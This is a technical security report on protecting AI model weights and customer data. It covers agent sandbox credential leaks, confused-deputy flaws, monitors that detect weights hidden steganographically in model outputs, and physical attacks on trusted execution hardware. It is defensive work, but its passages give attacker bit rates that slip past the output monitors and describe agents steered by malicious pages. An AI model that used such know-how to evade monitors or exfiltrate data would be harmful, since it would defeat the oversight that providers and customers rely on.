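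The flaws got wider attention in late September, when the security company BeyondTrust published its analysis. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Firecracker's isolation kept the researchers inside the sandbox, but they could still read the temporary credentials that AWS had supplied to it. An attacker needed a way to influence the package name, a vulnerable version of the kit, and a sandbox to which the customer had attached a role, meaning an identity with permissions in the customer's AWS account. An agent that reads a malicious web page or code repository could supply the package name without anyone at the customer's company typing it.

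The credentials came from the virtual machine's own metadata service. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* points out that code in a sandbox without internet access may be unable to contact most AWS services, but an attacker who gets the credentials out can use them from another computer. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* found that one permission was enough to read the credentials of any AgentCore role, without going through the agent or its safeguards.

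Code could send credentials out more easily than customers had reason to expect. BeyondTrust (2026) found that AgentCore's "Sandbox" network mode still allowed DNS queries, which look up the network address for a website's name. Code could hide data in the names it looked up and receive instructions in the replies. By 22 April, AWS had stopped data from leaving this way.

The default permissions made the problem worse. According to SecureWorld's *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor*, the standard role in AWS's starter kit for AgentCore could read everything in the customer's S3 file storage. A program that only draws charts doesn't need that access. In these cases the attacker would reach the customer's AWS account, not Amazon's own systems or the weights of its models.

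The same mistake can expose the operator when the credentials are the operator's own. Attacking Cloud Service Providers describes Unit 42's research on Vertex AI, where a custom training job ran under an identity that Google managed. Starting the job required only one permission, but the identity could read and write all of a customer's file storage. Customers couldn't export fine-tuned language models from Google's web page, but another built-in identity could read the storage that held the fine-tuning files. Google recommends replacing the default identity with a narrower one that the customer controls.

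An operator can reduce what stolen credentials are worth in four steps:

1. Give each job an identity of its own that can read only that job's input and write only its output.
2. Make the credentials expire when the job ends.
3. Block the metadata service from customer code. If the job needs to read a file, a small program outside the sandbox can fetch it, so the credentials never enter the sandbox.
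4. Refuse all network connections from the sandbox, including DNS, except the ones the job needs.

These measures barely slow the job, since it does the same calculations as before. Most of the work is in setting them up. Someone also has to maintain the list of allowed addresses, and customers will complain when a package fails to install because its address isn't on it. The network rules also need to run outside the tenant, where customer code can't imitate or change the program that enforces them, as it could at SAP.

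### The confused-deputy problem

An attacker sometimes doesn't need to steal a service's credentials, because the service will use them on the attacker's behalf. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users of its compiler could name a file for debugging output, and the compiler was allowed to write in the directory that held Tymshare's billing records. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, though the user had no right to access it.

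The Triton flaw works the same way, since the client couldn't open the server's private memory but could tell the server to open it. The SGLang image link is another example. The customer can't reach an internal address, but the inference server can, so the customer tells the server to fetch an "image" from there.

Fine-tuning services are an obvious place for this mistake. Suppose a provider's service has permission to read training files in every customer's connected storage. An attacker who has taken over customer A's account requests a model trained on one of customer B's files. The storage system releases the file because the request comes from the provider's service, which has permission to read it. The attacker then prompts the new model to try to recover the file's contents.

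Stronger isolation doesn't prevent this, because every component is doing what its permissions allow. The provider has to make the decision depend on who asked:

- The service passes along a token that represents customer A, and the storage system checks that token instead of the service's own identity.
- If the service has to use its own identity, customer B's storage accepts it only when it is acting for customer B. AWS supports this with conditions that name the account for which a service is working.
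- Customers choose from files that they have already registered and never supply a raw address or internal name.

A token for each customer is the strongest of these measures, because the service no longer has broad permissions for an attacker to use. It also takes the most work, since every system that handles the request has to support the token. Conditions are easier to add to an existing service but easier to forget, and a single missing one can leave a customer's files exposed.

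### How Amazon Bedrock keeps weights away from customers

A cloud platform that serves another company's model has to protect the weights from the platform's customers and keep customers' data from the model's maker. Amazon Bedrock does this with separate AWS accounts. By default, an identity in one account can't read anything in another.

AWS keeps each model provider's software in a separate deployment account in every region where Bedrock operates. Only the Bedrock team can access these accounts.

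A customer's credential works only at Bedrock's public interface, so it doesn't give access to the deployment account. Even administrator rights in the customer's AWS account give no additional access to the weights.

Separate accounts also limit how far a break-in can spread. If an attacker found a flaw in one maker's inference software, the credentials on the server running it should open only that maker's account in that region. The other makers' weights would be in different accounts.

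However, an attacker could still get through this arrangement with a request. A customer's text has to reach a program that can read the weights, and a flaw like the one in vLLM's embeddings could let the attacker run code inside the deployment account. The maker also has to trust the Bedrock team, which operates the accounts. AWS's description doesn't show how well the company controls its own staff or the shared systems that manage all these accounts, so a maker could reasonably ask for outside tests of both before handing over its best model.

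### One-way private links

Many large customers don't want their requests to travel over the public internet, so cloud platforms offer private links, such as AWS PrivateLink. The customer gets a private address inside its own network, and traffic sent to that address goes through the cloud company's network to one service.

Only the customer's side can open a connection over these links. The service can reply on that connection, but it can't use the link to explore the customer's network. The provider benefits too, because the customer's machines can reach only the service the provider has chosen to offer. When two companies join their networks directly, machines on each side may be able to contact many machines on the other, and a mistake in the firewall rules can expose internal systems like the ones at SAP.

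A private link can also make a stolen credential less useful. If the customer's rules accept a credential only when the request arrives through the customer's link, a thief who copies the credential to another computer can't use it. An endpoint policy, a set of rules on the link itself, can allow only the customer's own accounts. This stops an intruder inside the network from sending the customer's files to the intruder's own account on the same AI service.

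Neither rule stops an intruder who uses the customer's own credential on an approved machine, and a list of allowed addresses does not either. The link also does not block a malicious video. The provider should therefore apply the same limits, monitoring and input checks to private traffic as to requests from the internet. The provider still has to inspect what reaches its own servers, though some customers will object that they paid for a private connection. That connection keeps their traffic private from outsiders on the network, not from the provider.

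## Slowing the theft of weights through ordinary responses

If the barriers around customers' code fail, an attacker who starts in one customer's tenant could take control of an inference server. The attacker can then read the weights but still has to get them out of the data centre. The provider can block most outgoing connections from that server, but it can't block the model's responses, because customers are paying for them.

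An attacker could hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers, a technique called steganography, and collect them through an ordinary customer account. A hijacked account would suit this well because its requests appear to come from a real business. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes this threat and a defence against it. One of its recommendations is that the server send messages only in reply to customer requests, which forces the attacker to have an account to receive the weights.

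Researchers have modelled the theft of weights through ordinary responses, but so far their studies report no real case. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained an API key that worked for Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody accessed the weights, according to a summary of Anthropic's later findings in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Limits on outgoing traffic

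Weights are much larger than most things a thief might steal, and the time needed to copy them depends on the speed of the connection:

*time = size of the weights ÷ outgoing rate*

Sending one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. Text needs even less bandwidth. A server that generates 10,000 tokens a second across all its customers, at about four bytes per token, sends 40 kilobytes a second. If the provider caps the server's output at that rate, sending a terabyte takes about 289 days.

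The cap has to cover the servers as a group, because a thousand compromised servers could each send a different part of the weights and finish in about seven hours. The provider also needs to limit how much any one account can receive.

Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls. They restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, and Anthropic's security systems can block traffic that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. The company expects eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to remove the weights before being caught. In a fuller report that month, Anthropic called the control experimental and said that it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. It also said that to set the limits, it had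 to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect attacks.

Anthropic was still using the limits in 2026. Its February risk report lists them first among ten notable controls and says that employees also watch for jobs that use unusual amounts of outgoing bandwidth. The August report lists the same kinds of control, but rud.is points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* explains that the company leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers. That is reasonable, but without the actual limit, nobody outside the company can work out how long a theft would take.

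Anthropic designed these protections mainly against criminals and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop government attackers with new methods, or insiders who can access systems that process weights. According to rud.is, the August report says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. It also says the incentive to steal weights will probably grow as providers close other routes, such as distillation.

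A provider can't set a traffic limit below what honest customers need, so to slow a theft further it has to check the content of the answers. Simple filters can catch long strings of numbers or very improbable text, but an attacker can avoid them by hiding the weights in answers that read naturally.

### Recomputing an answer with the same seed

The provider has an advantage because it knows exactly how its model should have written each answer. A model usually chooses its next token partly at random. A number called a seed determines all the random draws, so the same model with the same seed should make the same choices.

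Many servers use a method called Gumbel-Max sampling. The server takes the model's score for each token, adds a random number produced from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total:

*chosen token = the one with the highest (score + temperature × seeded noise)*

The temperature is a setting that controls how much the randomness matters. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking answers as follows:

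1. The gateway records each request, the answer, the seed, and the version of the model and its code.
2. A separate, trusted verification server picks a random sample of these records.
3. It runs each request and its finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the scores at every position in one pass.
4. It adds the seeded noise to find out which token the server should have sent at each position.
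5. It compares those tokens with the ones the customer received, and the security team reviews large discrepancies.

Step 3 uses the finished answer because one different word can change everything the model writes afterwards. This also makes checking faster than writing, since a model can read existing text in parallel, typically at three to ten times the speed at which it writes new text.

The provider can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

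Replay works only if the attacker can't choose the seeds, alter the records or predict which answers the provider will check. The provider should therefore generate the seeds itself rather than let customers set them. The verification server also needs protection, because it holds a copy of the weights. It only has to send out a verdict on each answer, so the provider can limit its outgoing traffic much more tightly than that of the servers that answer customers. Replay can't detect data hidden in the timing of answers, so the provider needs a separate defense against that, such as sending tokens at a steady pace.

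Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed the scoring method behind this kind of replay in *DiFR*. They also tested fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which can reveal the use of a cheaper version of the model after only two tokens. These fingerprints don't help against hidden data, because a compromised server can choose its text first and then calculate a matching fingerprint.

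### Why honest answers don't match exactly

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On an inference server, the order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. The difference can change which token the server outputs when two are nearly tied.

Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always took its highest-scoring token. In their own tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when the server and the verifier used the same seed. When a token didn't match, there were usually only two or three plausible tokens.

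Special software can remove much of this noise if the provider keeps the hardware and the inference program fixed. The verifier could then require an exact match. But large providers often use several kinds of chip and change their software to make it faster.

A verifier should at least use the same setup as the server it checks. When Karvonen and colleagues did this, they could reliably detect even small changes in all three models they tested. When they set the threshold to allow for several hardware setups, their standard score could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, though it still caught larger changes.

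Replay can also find faults, so a provider might reasonably build a replay system even if it is never attacked. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks.

### How much can still leak

Rinberg and colleagues calculate the most that an attacker could send while using only tokens that the verifier would accept. If only one token is acceptable at some position, the attacker has no choice there and can't send anything. Two acceptable tokens can carry one bit, and four can carry two. For a whole answer, the limit is the sum over all its positions:

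*hidden bits ≤ sum of log₂(number of acceptable tokens at each position)*

In the researchers' simplified model, about 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. That gives an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits for an attacker who could send any token.

The verifier classifies each token as "safe", "suspicious" or "dangerous". A safe token fits the seed well. A suspicious token fits it badly, but the model's raw scores still rank it near the top. A dangerous token fits badly and ranks lower. Separating suspicious tokens from dangerous ones lets the verifier accept some odd but plausible tokens without accepting the whole vocabulary.

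The researchers tested this on four open models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they held the possible leak below 0.5% of what an unrestricted attacker could send. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a system that sends out a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of about one.

The 200 days come from dividing one day by 0.5%. But the one-day figure assumes that the attacker can fill all the traffic with raw weights, which even a simple text filter would probably detect. A careful attacker would already be sending much less weight data to look normal, so replay would slow that attacker by a factor of less than 200.

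The calculation also assumes the worst case, and a real attacker would probably leak less. But an attacker who controls the receiving account can choose its prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain from prompts that give the model many nearly tied choices. Some methods of speeding up a model also accept any sufficiently likely token, which could increase the leak.

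The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as below 10⁻² (1%) in its abstract, but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in its list of contributions. The results don't show which is correct, because they present the rates only as curves, and the discussion just calls the rate "minimal".

That difference has a large effect on whole answers. If false flags are independent, a 500-token honest answer has a 99% chance of at least one false flag at the higher rate and about a 5% chance at the lower rate. Even at the lower rate, there would be far too many false flags for a provider to treat each flagged token as a break-in. Rinberg and colleagues let the provider decide how to combine the flags.

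### Combining evidence from many answers

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a way to combine them. Its monitor looks at whole answers and adds up weak evidence over time, so a patient attacker can't hide just by keeping each answer unremarkable.

The monitor considers how close the choice between tokens was as well as whether there was a mismatch. Counting the answers with a mismatch wouldn't work, because 41% to 87% of honest answers had at least one. In the closest ties, roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens mismatched, compared with fewer than 0.1% where one token was far ahead of the next. A mismatch is therefore much more suspicious when one token was far ahead.

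The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. After each answer, it asks whether the answer contained a mismatch where the gap between the top two tokens was at least a certain size. It then updates the score:

*new score = old score × [1 + λ × (A − q)]*

*A* is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The provider measures *q* beforehand, as a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. *λ* controls how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor sets *λ* using only earlier answers, and leaves it at zero unless these mismatches have been more common than *q*.

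Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is at its maximum, which in this case is 5. An answer with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If honest answers trigger the event 10% of the time, the average multiplier is:

*0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1*

The score therefore does not tend to grow on honest traffic. If a compromised server triggered the event in every answer, the score would pass 900 after four answers.

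The monitor runs seven versions of this test, each with a different minimum gap, and raises an alarm when their average score reaches 200. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that the provider measured *q* too low. The total risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs.

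That limit applies to each monitor. A provider that runs a separate monitor for each of 10,000 servers should plan for up to about 100 false alarms over the monitors' lifetime. But using one monitor for all the servers could hide the signal from a single compromised machine.

### Results against two attackers

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models against two simulated attackers. The weaker attacker can't see the seed, so it doesn't know which token the verifier expects. The stronger attacker knows the seed and can restrict its changes to close ties, where honest mismatches are common. The researchers simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each setting.

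| Model | Weaker attacker: median answers before an alarm | Stronger attacker: share of streams caught, by hidden bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% at 0.007, 46% at 0.018, 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% at 0.010, 100% at 0.026, 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% at 0.010, 0% at 0.024, 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% at 0.007, 0% at 0.017, 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every stream and never raised a false alarm. Against the stronger attacker, it worked well on two models but almost never worked on the other two, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. They also had three to four times as many honest mismatches, which made the attack easier to hide. The researchers warn that four models are too few to show that mixture-of-experts models are always harder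 to protect.

The researchers also tested a simple rule based on Rinberg and colleagues' classes, which raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. It flagged between 98.4% and 100% of the honest streams and none of the weaker attacker's streams. The attacker used only tokens that the model ranked highly, so none were classed as dangerous. In honest answers, the random draw sometimes picked a low-ranked token, and a mismatch there set off the alarm. Each stream contained 250 answers, and one dangerous token was enough to flag it, so the rate for individual honest answers could be much lower. Rinberg and colleagues did not propose raising an alarm at the first dangerous token.

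If the provider keeps the seed, and the step that uses it, on a separate machine, someone who takes over the inference server may be limited to the weaker of the two attacks. The researchers also tested the stronger attacker because they don't assume that the seed would stay secret after a full break-in.

Providers can also make hidden data harder to recover by leaving token scores out of API responses. Both simulated attackers relied on a receiver who could see the scores of the leading tokens, which Anthropic's API doesn't return. Providers that restrict these scores to protect the last layer of their model therefore also block this version of the attack. An attacker could still use a slower method that needs only the text.

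The tests were easier than real service in one respect, because the server handled one request at a time. Production systems can be much noisier. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers diverged at about 5% of the points they reached. Answers from a model on the researchers' own machine diverged at only 0.2%.

The promised false-alarm rate also holds only if the provider measured honest traffic before any break-in, with the same model, hardware and mix of prompts. If customers start asking very different questions, the provider has to measure again. An attacker who hijacks an account can cause such a shift alone by choosing its prompts.

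Replay requires the text of the answers it checks, which could conflict with a customer's zero-data-retention contract. The monitor needs only seven yes-or-no results per answer, so if the contract allows it, a provider could replay a sampled answer within minutes, keep those results and delete the text.

After an alarm, the provider should isolate the server and limit the accounts that received the suspicious answers. Some of those accounts may belong to other victims.

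### What a slow leak can carry

Suppose that an attacker can send 0.03 bits per token without triggering an alarm, as the stronger attacker did on Qwen3-30B-A3B for 250 answers. The number of tokens needed is the size of the secret in bits divided by 0.03:

| What the attacker wants to send | Size in bits | Tokens needed | Answers of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 | About 8,500 | 18 |
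| A 2 KB message from another customer | 16,000 | About 530,000 | About 1,070 |
| 1 TB of weights | 8 × 10¹² | About 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | About 530 billion |

A provider that sends a terabyte of text a day, or roughly 250 billion tokens, would need almost three years to send enough answers to carry the weights. By then the model would probably be out of date. All those answers would also have to reach accounts that the attacker can read. The three distillation campaigns in Anthropic's February report collected about 16 million answers. If each answer were 500 tokens long, that many could carry only about 30 megabytes, or 0.003% of the weights.

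Replay is therefore a strong defence against copying a large model through its answers, if the attacker has no faster way to get the weights out. It does very little to protect small secrets, because the attacker could send an encryption key in 18 answers, while the monitor typically needed 30 or more answers to catch the stronger attacker on Qwen3-32B.

Even the weaker attacker might have time to send a key. At the tested rates and with answers of average length, that attacker could send roughly 130 to 740 bits before the median alarm. On three of the four models, that is more than enough to send a 256-bit key.

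Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs to steal only its key to read them. The provider should therefore keep backup keys, and any other credentials the model doesn't need, off its inference servers. It can't keep customers' prompts off those servers, because a server has to read a prompt to answer it. If the provider finds that someone has controlled a server, it should replace every key that server could read, even if the monitor never raised an alarm.

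## Protecting weights that run on a customer's hardware

Limits on outgoing traffic and checks on answers work because the weights are in a data centre that the provider or a cloud company controls. Some customers want the model in their own building, on a machine that their administrators run. An attacker who takes over those administrators' accounts has the kind of control that an attacker on an API would need several break-ins to get. If the attacker can then read the weights, the provider's traffic limits don't help, because someone can copy the files to a disk and carry it out of the building.

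### Why customers want closed models on site

NVIDIA names financial services, healthcare and the public sector as the main industries with this need. Fortanix, which sells software for managing encryption keys, says privacy laws and rules about where data may be stored keep much of their most sensitive data on their own premises. A local model also answers faster, and NVIDIA adds that costs are easier to predict when a customer doesn't pay for each token. Both companies sell products for this purpose, but the Turkish bank Akbank's early use of Amazon's on-premises service suggests the demand is real.

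These customers ask for closed models when open ones aren't good enough for the work. An open model's weights wouldn't need protection, because anyone may download them.

Encrypting the weights isn't enough to protect them, because the chips need the unencrypted values to compute an answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that methods for calculating directly on encrypted data are not yet practical for AI models at this scale. The weights therefore have to exist in readable form somewhere inside the customer's machine. The usual way to protect them there is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps code and data unreadable to the machine's owner and operating system.

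### A protected start, step by step

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture runs the model in a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment. With some details filled in from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper, a start goes like this:

1. The model provider encrypts the weights and delivers them with the software that runs them. The decryption key stays in a separate key store.
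2. The customer's administrators start the virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host operating system never sees, and takes a measurement, or digital fingerprint, of the software it loads.
3. The processor signs a report containing that measurement, and the graphics chip signs a report of its own. The virtual machine also creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in the processor's report.
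4. A key-release service checks the signatures against the chipmakers' certificates and compares the measurements with a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. The message crosses the customer's network, but only the virtual machine can open it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the graphics chip over an encrypted link.

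The weights are stored unencrypted in the graphics chip's own memory, according to Verma and Drean's *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026). Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains that hardware firewalls on the chip stop the host from reading that memory.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says that attestation typically happens once, at the start, so it doesn't delay individual requests. But this means that removing a version from the approved list doesn't stop a machine that already has the key. Fortanix says its software ends the job if the machine leaves the approved state. A provider can also build the image to shut down after a day or a week unless the service approves it again.

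### Who runs each part

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties and sets out what each one should be unable to read. The consequences of a compromise differ a great deal:

| Party | What it runs | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the software image and the rules for releasing the key | Ship an image that leaks the weights or the customer's data |
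| Platform operator, often the customer's own administrators | The servers, network and storage | Stop the service, and attempt side-channel or physical attacks, but not read the weights with ordinary tools |
| Supplier of the protection software | The programs that measure the machine and check the evidence | Make false evidence pass |
| Key-release authority | The approved list and the key store | Approve a program of the attacker's own and send it the key |
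| Application developer | The gateway, user accounts and logs | Expose the customer's prompts and misuse the model, but not read the weights |
| Chipmaker | The certificates behind each chip's signature | Vouch for machines that offer no protection |

An attacker who compromises a customer usually falls in both the second and fifth rows. The design can withstand such an attacker as long as the customer doesn't also run the key-release service. Fortanix sells its key store both as an online service and as equipment for the customer's premises. If the customer's administrators manage the equipment, an attacker who hijacks one account might be able to both start a machine and approve it.

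### Where to keep the key

Of the three places for the key store that Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare, the most convenient is a cloud company's key service, in the model owner's account. But anyone who takes over an administrator's account there can edit the release rules and decrypt the weights without breaking into a protected machine. The model owner can avoid that risk by building a key store on its own computer, but it must then check attestation correctly and secure a connection over the internet.

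The third option puts the key store inside the trusted execution environment, so the key never leaves it. According to the paper, RAND's two highest security levels for weights effectively require this. On a customer's premises, however, the provider would lose the useful ability to block the next startup remotely.

For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key store offline until someone needs to load the weights. This suits a customer's site well because a server that runs for months needs the key only when it restarts. A person at the provider can call the customer and ask why the server restarted before connecting the store.

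The customer keeps the encrypted file, so if the key leaks years later, anyone who copied the file can decrypt the weights. The provider should encrypt each customer's copy with a different key so that a leaked key opens only that customer's copy, although a thief needs only one copy to get the weights.

### How Anthropic's paper differs from NVIDIA's design

The two designs use nearly the same sequence of attestation and key release but differ on who may inspect the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program inside the protected environment to be a generic loader that contains no secrets. All the parties can then read its source code, build it and check that their result is identical to the delivered program. Without that check, the party that builds the program could add a hidden function that leaks someone else's data.

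NVIDIA says the parties don't ordinarily need to review each other's source code. They agree on signed files, measurements and logging rules instead, though NVIDIA accepts that some sensitive deployments may need a review or an outside audit. Not sharing source code is easier for providers that want to keep their inference software secret, but the customer has to take more on trust.

NVIDIA also protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this gives attackers more software to target than a smaller environment would. They recommend leaving out every program and library that the model doesn't need.

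### Attacks outside the design

NVIDIA says the architecture doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels or physical attack. It also doesn't protect against malicious images from the model provider, applications that log customers' data, or denial of service.

**Vulnerable inference code** is probably the easiest of these for a remote attacker to use. Attestation proves which program is running but doesn't prove that it is safe. If the approved image contains a version of vLLM with the video flaw, the key-release service will correctly approve the machine, but an attacker who controls the customer's network can still send it a malicious video and run code next to the decrypted weights.

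After fixing a flaw in the image, the provider also has to remove the old version from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker who kept a copy can start it, let it collect the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Once the old version is removed from the list, the system of any customer that hasn't updated will fail to restart, so the provider should agree on a deadline for updates with each customer in advance.

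A compromised key-release administrator can defeat these protections by adding one measurement to the approved list. The provider can require two people to approve each change and log every key release in a place where neither of them can erase the record.

Side channels are indirect signs, such as timing or patterns in encrypted memory, that reveal what a protected program is doing. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that used them to extract model weights. Outside experts have trouble judging how much of this risk remains in NVIDIA's graphics chips. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct how the chips' protection system works, and in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* they describe it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

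### Which suppliers use it, and how much speed they lose

For example, Fortanix quotes an engineer at ElevenLabs, which makes closed AI voice models, as saying that government, healthcare and finance organisations can run the company's models on their own servers. The quotation doesn't include how many do.

Some similar-sounding projects and services are different. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a Cohere-operated service that uses the same kind of hardware to hide customers' prompts from Cohere itself. Red Hat's 2025 work with the company Tinfoil on encrypted delivery of models was exploratory and not a supported product. In Amazon's on-premises service for Claude, AWS still operates the machines.

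Measured slowdowns from confidential computing vary widely. NVIDIA's headline figure is 98% of normal performance, but its table shows losses of up to 7.5%. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) report losses in between.

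| Source | Graphics chip | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0% to 7.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1% to 3% less output when well configured, 30% to 40% with standard software |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | About 1% more delay between tokens with adapted software, about 30% to over 100% without |
| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | 13% to 27% less output |
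| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* | H100 | 17.7% and 21.1% less output on two models |

Most of these figures come from companies that sell confidential computing, including Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work. Still, several of the companies published results unfavorable to their own products, and they broadly agree on the cause of the slowdown. The graphics chip calculates about as fast as before, but every command or piece of data that crosses from the processor must be encrypted.

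Asad and Grunseid found that protection added about 12 microseconds to each command. Their test program sent about 181 commands for every step of the model. When it sent them separately, each step took 2.41 times as long as without protection. When it recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single command, each step took 1.04 times as long.

A customer can therefore avoid most of the performance loss with the right software. A 3% loss requires about 3% more chips for the same output, while a 30% loss requires 43% more. Small sites should test their own workload first, because the fixed overhead of each step has the most effect when few people use the model at once. In Verma and Drean's worst case, a single user on eight chips with unadapted software waited more than twice as long for each token.

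### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in 2025 show that someone who can open a server can cheaply defeat its trusted execution environment. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

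| Attack | Access | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to a server with older DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestation for Intel's SGX, within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | Brief physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Readable data from SGX's protected memory, and a way around attestation for AMD's SEV |
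| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with current DDR5 memory, plus control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX, and signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP |

SGX, TDX, SEV and SEV-SNP are the chipmakers' names for their protected environments. The details of WireTap come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. KU Leuven says an attacker can use Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

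*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains how the third attack works. The processor's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An observer who can't read the data can still see when it repeats.

When Intel's software signs an attestation report, it looks up values in a small table, and the secret key determines which ones. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each table entry, then watched which entries the software read. Each match revealed a few bits of the key, and they recovered the whole key from a single signature. They needed control of the operating system to place the table on the one memory channel they could watch. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as a three-minute attack. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for watching a memory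 channel at around $170,000.

With the stolen key, the researchers could sign a report stating that any program was running under protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer while their own program ran unprotected. They don't report stealing an AI model's weights. But a key-release service that accepted such a report would send the model's decryption key to the attacker's program, and an attacker who had the encrypted file could then read the weights.

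*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that needs no interposer. It uses only software to extract the root secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. An intruder with deep control of such a server might be able to carry out the attack remotely. A provider should leave that processor off its approved list.

### The chipmakers' reply

Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) said it had stated this limit in 2021 and would not register the first two attacks as vulnerabilities. It added that an optional integrity check on newer processors can help against Battering RAM's method. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the third attack, which affects Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 line. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution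 Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations.

A fix would take new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that an earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Intel discontinued that design, partly for performance reasons, and Sakurai doesn't expect a robust hardware fix soon.

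The reply is reasonable for a large cloud data centre. The cloud company guards the building, and the customers whose code runs there can't get in, so the protected environment only has to stop software attacks.

Physical security doesn't work nearly as well in a customer's building, because the provider is relying on the customer's guards to protect the weights from the customer. A customer that wants the weights can open the server whenever it likes, and a government that hosts the model could do the same or order its technicians to. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's requirement that, for models at the two highest security levels, the trusted execution environment protect against physical attacks. By the chipmakers' own account, current Intel and AMD processors don't meet this requirement.

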